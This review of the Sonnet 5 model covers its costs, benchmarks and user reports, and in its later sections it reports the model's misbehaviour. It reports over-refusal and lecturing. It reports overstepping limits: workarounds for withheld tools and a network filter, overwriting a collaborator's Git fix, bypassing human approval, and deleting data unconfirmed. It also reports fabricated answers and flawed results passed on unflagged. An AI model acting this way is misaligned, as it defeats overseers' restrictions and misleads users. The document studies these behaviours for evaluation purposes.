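Opus 4.8 appears to be better value for some harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet 5 used more than three times as many tokens as Opus 4.8 and solved about half as many tasks. Unless an unusually large share of those tokens came from the cache, Sonnet 5 cost more than Opus 4.8, even at its $2/$10 pricing.

On SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 at max effort only matches Opus 4.8 at low effort. On CursorBench, Sonnet 5 costs $4.30 at max and Opus 4.8 costs $2.02 at low. If costs on SWE-bench Pro follow the same pattern, Opus 4.8 would match Sonnet 5's result there for less than half the money.

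### Cost per solved task

A cheap attempt is no bargain if it usually fails. A simple way to allow for this is to calculate:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

If each attempt costs $1 and an agent succeeds half the time, a customer needs two attempts on average and pays $2 per solved task.

If we treat CursorBench scores at high effort, the default, as success rates, Sonnet 5 costs $2.13 / 0.569 = $3.74 per solved task at the current price. This is 31% less than Opus 4.8, which costs $3.15 / 0.580 = $5.43. At $3/$15, Sonnet 5 would have cost $3.19 / 0.569 = $5.61, slightly more than Opus 4.8.

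The formula assumes that another attempt has the same chance of success as the first. But Sonnet 5 failed 40 of the 108 Toolathlon tasks on all three attempts, and a fourth attempt at most of them would probably have wasted money.

It also leaves out the cost of finding the failures. Someone has to check the agent's work, and that person's time can easily cost more than the tokens. Adding the cost of a check to each attempt gives:

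cost per solved task = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

At low effort, Opus 4.8 becomes cheaper than Sonnet 5 once checking each failure costs more than about $9, or a few minutes of a well-paid programmer's time, because Opus 4.8 fails less often. At high effort, the break-even point is about $50, but this figure depends on a 1.1-point difference between the models' scores, which is too small to rely on.

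### A test on everyday development work

*Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (Microsoft, 2026) compares Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, at the $2/$10 price and each model's default effort level. Each model ran five times on each of 15 tasks, for 150 runs in total.

On three of the tasks, which involved upgrading a software project, Sonnet 5 cost $2.01 per run and Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.55. Sonnet 5 attempted the right upgrade in every run, while Sonnet 4.6 did so in 60% of runs. The cost per run that attempted the right upgrade was therefore $2.01 for Sonnet 5 and $0.92 for Sonnet 4.6, so Sonnet 5 was still more than twice as expensive. Neither model configured the project correctly in any run, so if a solved task requires correct configuration, the cost per solved task is undefined for both.

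On the other 12 tasks, which were about designing software systems, Sonnet 5 cost less per run than Sonnet 4.6 ($0.47 compared with $0.54), even though it used 12 times as many tokens at the median. Microsoft doesn't fully explain how both figures can be true. Caching may be the reason, since 12 million tokens from Sonnet 5's cache cost $2.40 (12 × $0.20), while one million new input tokens cost $3 with Sonnet 4.6. On the tasks where both models produced usable designs, Sonnet 5 met 78% of the quality criteria and Sonnet 4.6 met 90%.

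Sonnet 5's token use also varied widely between runs. On one design task, it used 16,000 tokens in one run and 6.6 million in another, with the same instructions. If all 6.6 million had been input tokens, they would have cost between $1.32 and $13.20, depending on how many came from the cache. The average cost per task is therefore little help in estimating the most a single job could cost.

Higher effort levels also make users wait longer. Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5 took about 2 seconds to start its answer at medium effort, 11 at high, 19 at xhigh and 118 at max. Someone working alongside the model would notice the wait at max effort much more than a small difference in price.

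### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Companies were slow to switch to Sonnet 5. Willison (2026) quotes July figures from Ramp, which tracks spending by 70,000 companies that use its payment cards. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3% and Sonnet 5 for 3.6%. Sonnet 5 was only a month old, and shares of spending understate the use of cheaper models, but correcting for its lower price per token would not bring it close to Opus 4.8.

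By the end of July, Sonnet 5 was also competing with Opus 5, a stronger model that costs the same per token as Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5, at high and xhigh effort, could outperform both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 at a lower cost per task. On CursorBench 3.2, Opus 5 scored 62.8% at low effort for $2.55, while Sonnet 5 scored 61.5% at max effort and cost $4.30 even after the price cut.

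Customers could save far more by switching from Anthropic's models to another company's. Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 61.1% for $0.39 per task, about an eleventh of Sonnet 5's cost for nearly the same score.

Sonnet 5.5 has since made Sonnet 5 poor value at any effort level for this kind of coding. Cursor reports that on the harder CursorBench 4.0, Sonnet 5 scored 34.1% at max effort and cost $7.17 per task at its current price, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 39.2% at medium effort and cost $0.52.

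## Reports from testers, users and Anthropic's own staff

People who used Sonnet 5 for their own work noticed failures that benchmark makers hadn't thought to check for, such as its habit of building much more than they had asked for. They say it is persistent and often checks its own work, but is slower than Sonnet 4.6 and makes some mistakes that Opus 4.8 probably wouldn't. Their reports rarely show how often any of this happens, because most come from companies with something to sell or from users who chose to post.

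### Early customers

Anthropic gave some customers early access to Sonnet 5 and published selected comments from them at launch. In one, retold in Puter's *Claude Sonnet 5 Review*, an engineer asked the model to investigate a bug. Without further prompting, it wrote a test that reproduced the bug, fixed the bug, and then removed the fix to confirm that the bug came back.

That last step shows the test detects the bug. FrontierCode requires the same of an agent's tests, and Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 by a wide margin there. But Anthropic had no reason to publish disappointing comments, so this comment shows Sonnet 5 at its best.

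Flores and Vijay (2026), who work for CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, are more critical in *Claude Sonnet 5 review*. They asked Sonnet 5 to write a program, run simulations with it and keep tuning the output. It was still improving its solution when they came back from a meal, and it built the whole application without help. Unlike Sonnet 4.6, it also tended to write tests before the feature they checked.

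The same diligence was a nuisance on small jobs, where Sonnet 5 could add extra helper functions and write a test file longer than the feature itself. It also rewrote its plans mid-task more often than the two reviewers liked.

Puter, which gives developers access to AI models, ran a small test. It asked both Sonnets to give a 7% raise to everyone with at least five years at a company and 4% to everyone else. The list of start dates mixed day-first and month-first formats. One employee's start date was "06-07-2021", which could mean 7 June or 6 July. Puter ran the test on 3 July 2026, so the employee had reached five years if the date meant 7 June but was three days short if it meant 6 July.

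In Puter's test, Sonnet 5 noticed that a date was ambiguous, calculated both possible salaries, finished everything else and asked which date was right. Sonnet 4.6 assumed the date was in July. It warned that the employee was close to the cutoff, but not that the date was ambiguous. A wrong guess would have changed the salary by $2,820. Puter didn't test Opus 4.8, and it published only one answer from each model, so a second run might have gone differently.

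### Pilot use and internal monitoring

Anthropic also collected comments from staff and outside users who tried versions of Sonnet 5 before its release. The system card covers only comments about the model's behavior and character, so it doesn't show how well the model did the testers' work. Anthropic says none of the complaints was completely new for a Claude model.

Staff found that Sonnet 5 refused or lectured too much, especially with thinking turned off, and hedged too often on factual questions. It was also too quick to suspect that an attacker had hidden instructions in what it was reading. It sometimes followed instructions literally when they were probably irrelevant or accidental. Outside users also complained about refusals and reported occasional made-up facts and "overeager workarounds" when someone had deliberately withheld a tool.

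The workarounds are the most worrying of these for unattended work. If a company denies an agent access to email so that it can't contact customers, and the agent finds another way to send the message, the restriction has failed. Anthropic's automated monitoring found similar, though rare, attempts to get around a network filter during evaluations.

The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions, deliberate underperformance or long-running deception. However, Anthropic considers this result less informative than usual because its staff had used Sonnet 5 so little outside evaluations. If a problem occurred in one session out of 10,000, a review of 1,000 sessions would miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it monitored.

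These findings probably still stand, since ConductAtlas found no apparent change to the card's safety findings in the July revision.

### Whether its reports can be trusted

When an agent works alone, its final report may be the only thing anyone reads. To test whether models pass on flawed results, Anthropic had them analyze data that contained a trap. In some cases, the model received a program that handled bad data unreasonably, for example by counting broken measurements as zero. If eight sensors read 20 degrees and two broken ones count as zero, the average is 16 instead of 20. The model should correct the figure or tell the user about the problem.

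Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on this test but better than earlier models. The most common failure was that a model noticed the questionable logic and reported the number anyway. Someone who read only the report would not see the doubt, though it might be visible in the full transcript.

Anthropic found a starker example when it reviewed tens of thousands of transcripts from Sonnet 5's training. A user asked for the total cost of three water heaters as a dollar figure only, but the model couldn't open the catalogs it needed. In its thinking, it called its estimate "pure speculation", yet it answered "$8,400.00" without telling the user that it was a guess. Such fabrication became more common as training went on, especially on tasks that lacked the necessary information. The transcripts come from unfinished versions of the model, so they can't show how often the released version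 does this.

Anthropic also ran an automated audit of about 2,900 simulated sessions per model, in which one Claude model tried to provoke bad behavior and another graded the result. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on several measures of honesty:

- It was less prone to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't.
- It was less prone to leave out its own bad or lazy behavior.
- It was less prone to misrepresent what a file or tool had told it.

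On the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior, Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.8. Because many of the scenarios were designed to provoke misbehavior, the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often customers should expect a false report. Zapier counted how often agents reported success after failing an AutomationBench task, which is closer to what customers need, but its count doesn't include Sonnet 5.

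Two other tests in the card do give rates:

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK: contradicted its own stated belief under pressure | 13.3% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AA-Omniscience: wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 35.0% | 26.5% | 21.2% |
| AA-Omniscience: wrong answers, as a share of questions attempted | 42% | 36% | 27% |

MASK tests whether a user or a developer's instructions can push a model into saying something it has indicated is false. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge without web search and lets the model decline to answer. Sonnet 5 declined on 26.6% of questions. The last row is derived from the published scores.

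Sonnet 5 was therefore less likely than Opus 4.8 to say something it didn't believe, but more likely to believe something false. Anthropic mentions a warning that the second half of the training run was "unhealthy", which may have affected the factual results, but doesn't explain what went wrong.

### Doing more than the user asked

Some developers want an assistant that makes one small change and then waits. In a Hacker News discussion on release day, one wrote that models get worse at this as companies optimize them for working alone, and that such models "often start doing too much despite very strict/specific instructions".

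The developer had been using Sonnet 4.6 and was reacting to the announcement, not to Sonnet 5 itself. Another commenter suggested a commercial motive, arguing that AI companies can't justify their valuations by selling a programming assistant and need agents that replace engineers. By contrast, a mobile app developer with about 100,000 lines of code reported giving agents more and more responsibility without serious maintenance problems.

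There is some evidence that the worry applies to Sonnet 5. Flores and Vijay wrote that it "answers a small task with a small project", and during training Anthropic saw it add features nobody had requested.

Anthropic also found cases more damaging than unwanted features. In one, Sonnet 5 overwrote a collaborator's bug fix in Git, a system that records changes to code, after reasoning that the changes weren't "real". In another, it ran a Python command despite instructions banning "arbitrary" use of it, reasoning that the word "arbitrary" left some leeway.

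In the audit, Anthropic was concerned by Sonnet 5's tendency to bypass human approval. It sometimes created other agents to approve its work, or deleted information without asking for the required confirmation. Anthropic describes this behavior as rare overall but slightly more common than in its more capable models.

However, the same audit found that Sonnet 5 ignored explicit constraints less than Sonnet 4.6 did and took fewer reckless actions. Sonnet 5 may therefore do more unrequested work than Sonnet 4.6 while breaking fewer explicit rules. If so, it would help users who want a small change to state the limits, for example by naming the only file Sonnet 5 may edit.

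### Code review

CodeRabbit also ran a controlled comparison, in which it gave both Sonnets a fixed set of pull requests with known bugs. It measured the share of bugs each model found and the share of each model's comments that pointed to real problems (precision).

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | about 63% | 50–51% |
| Precision | about 29% | 38–40% |

Suppose there are 100 known bugs and each correct comment identifies one of them. Sonnet 4.6 would find 63 and write about 217 comments, 154 of them false alarms. Sonnet 5 would find about 50 and write about 130 comments, roughly 80 of them false alarms. A team that switched to Sonnet 5 would miss about 12 more bugs but have about 75 fewer false alarms to read. That would be a bad trade for a payment system, but a team that has started to ignore its automated reviewer might prefer it.

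The comments were cleaner in some respects, but at high effort Sonnet 5 made almost 80% more nitpicks than Sonnet 4.6. Raising the effort level roughly doubled the cost and barely increased the number of bugs found. On CursorBench, by contrast, higher effort raised Sonnet 5's score considerably.

Anthropic's card includes no test of code review, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 5 might be worse than Sonnet 4.6 at finding bugs. Sonnet 5 also scored lower than Sonnet 4.6 on the security test CyberGym, though the two results may have different causes. CodeRabbit doesn't give the number of pull requests, so we can't calculate a margin of error for the 12-point gap. Its review software may also suit the older models it was already using better.

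The company says Sonnet 5 reviews code nearly as well as flagship models such as Opus and costs much less, but it gives no figures for that comparison.

### Users' first impressions

Users who posted about Sonnet 5 in the first few days mostly compared it with Opus 4.8, and many praised its speed. Some developers preferred correcting a fast model to waiting for a slow one, at least in fields they knew well enough to spot its mistakes. CodeRabbit called Sonnet 5 slow, but compared it with Sonnet 4.6, so both judgments can be right. Vals AI's timings on Terminal-Bench also show Sonnet 5 finishing sooner than Opus 4.8. Its speed advantage may disappear at max effort, where one user found it took more than twice as long to think as Opus 4.8.

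Other users complained of sloppy answers or errors they were sure Opus would have avoided. Few described the errors or gave both models the same task. One reported a big increase in made-up facts, which is plausible if they were used to Opus 4.8 but doesn't match the AA-Omniscience comparison with Sonnet 4.6.

Several people suggested using Sonnet 5 as a helper, with Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planning the work and giving it the simpler parts. One user instead had Sonnet 5 coordinate other agents for eight hours, and found that it couldn't match Opus in that role. This is a single report, though it fits the BrowseComp results, where Opus 4.8 gained more than Sonnet 5 from working with several agents.

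The news site Decrypt had Sonnet 5 build a browser game. The model produced a working game in about 30 minutes but used 90% of a usage quota. A subscriber with the same allowance would have had to wait for it to reset before building a second game of that size, so the quota matters more to such users than the price per token.

### Evidence since the summer

Customers pointed out faults in Sonnet 5 when Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 in September. On Anthropic's product page for Sonnet, a company with clients in finance and healthcare reports that the new model rechecks data in source documents and catches errors that Sonnet 5 missed, which qualifies the June claim that Sonnet 5 checks its own work. Another customer says that Sonnet 5 searched the web too often. A third ran 2,441 finance tasks and found that Sonnet 5 used 497,000 tokens per answer, about four times as many as Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic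 selected these comments too, this time to promote the newer model.

Spending data avoids that kind of selection, but it measures popularity rather than quality. In the July figures from Ramp that Willison quotes, Opus 5 had 3.5% of spending and Sonnet 5 had 3.6%, even though Opus 5 was on sale for only the last eight days of the month. Adjusted for Opus 5's higher price per token, these figures imply that companies used roughly 50% more Opus 5 tokens than Sonnet 5 tokens per day on the market.

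Cheaper models gained a larger share of use later in the year. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* names the Sonnet series among the models behind the growth in AI use, and reports that the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. Some businesses told Ramp that they had set company-wide defaults to reduce the use of frontier models because standard models still performed well and cost less. The Sonnet series also includes Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.5, so Sonnet 5 may have contributed little to that growth.
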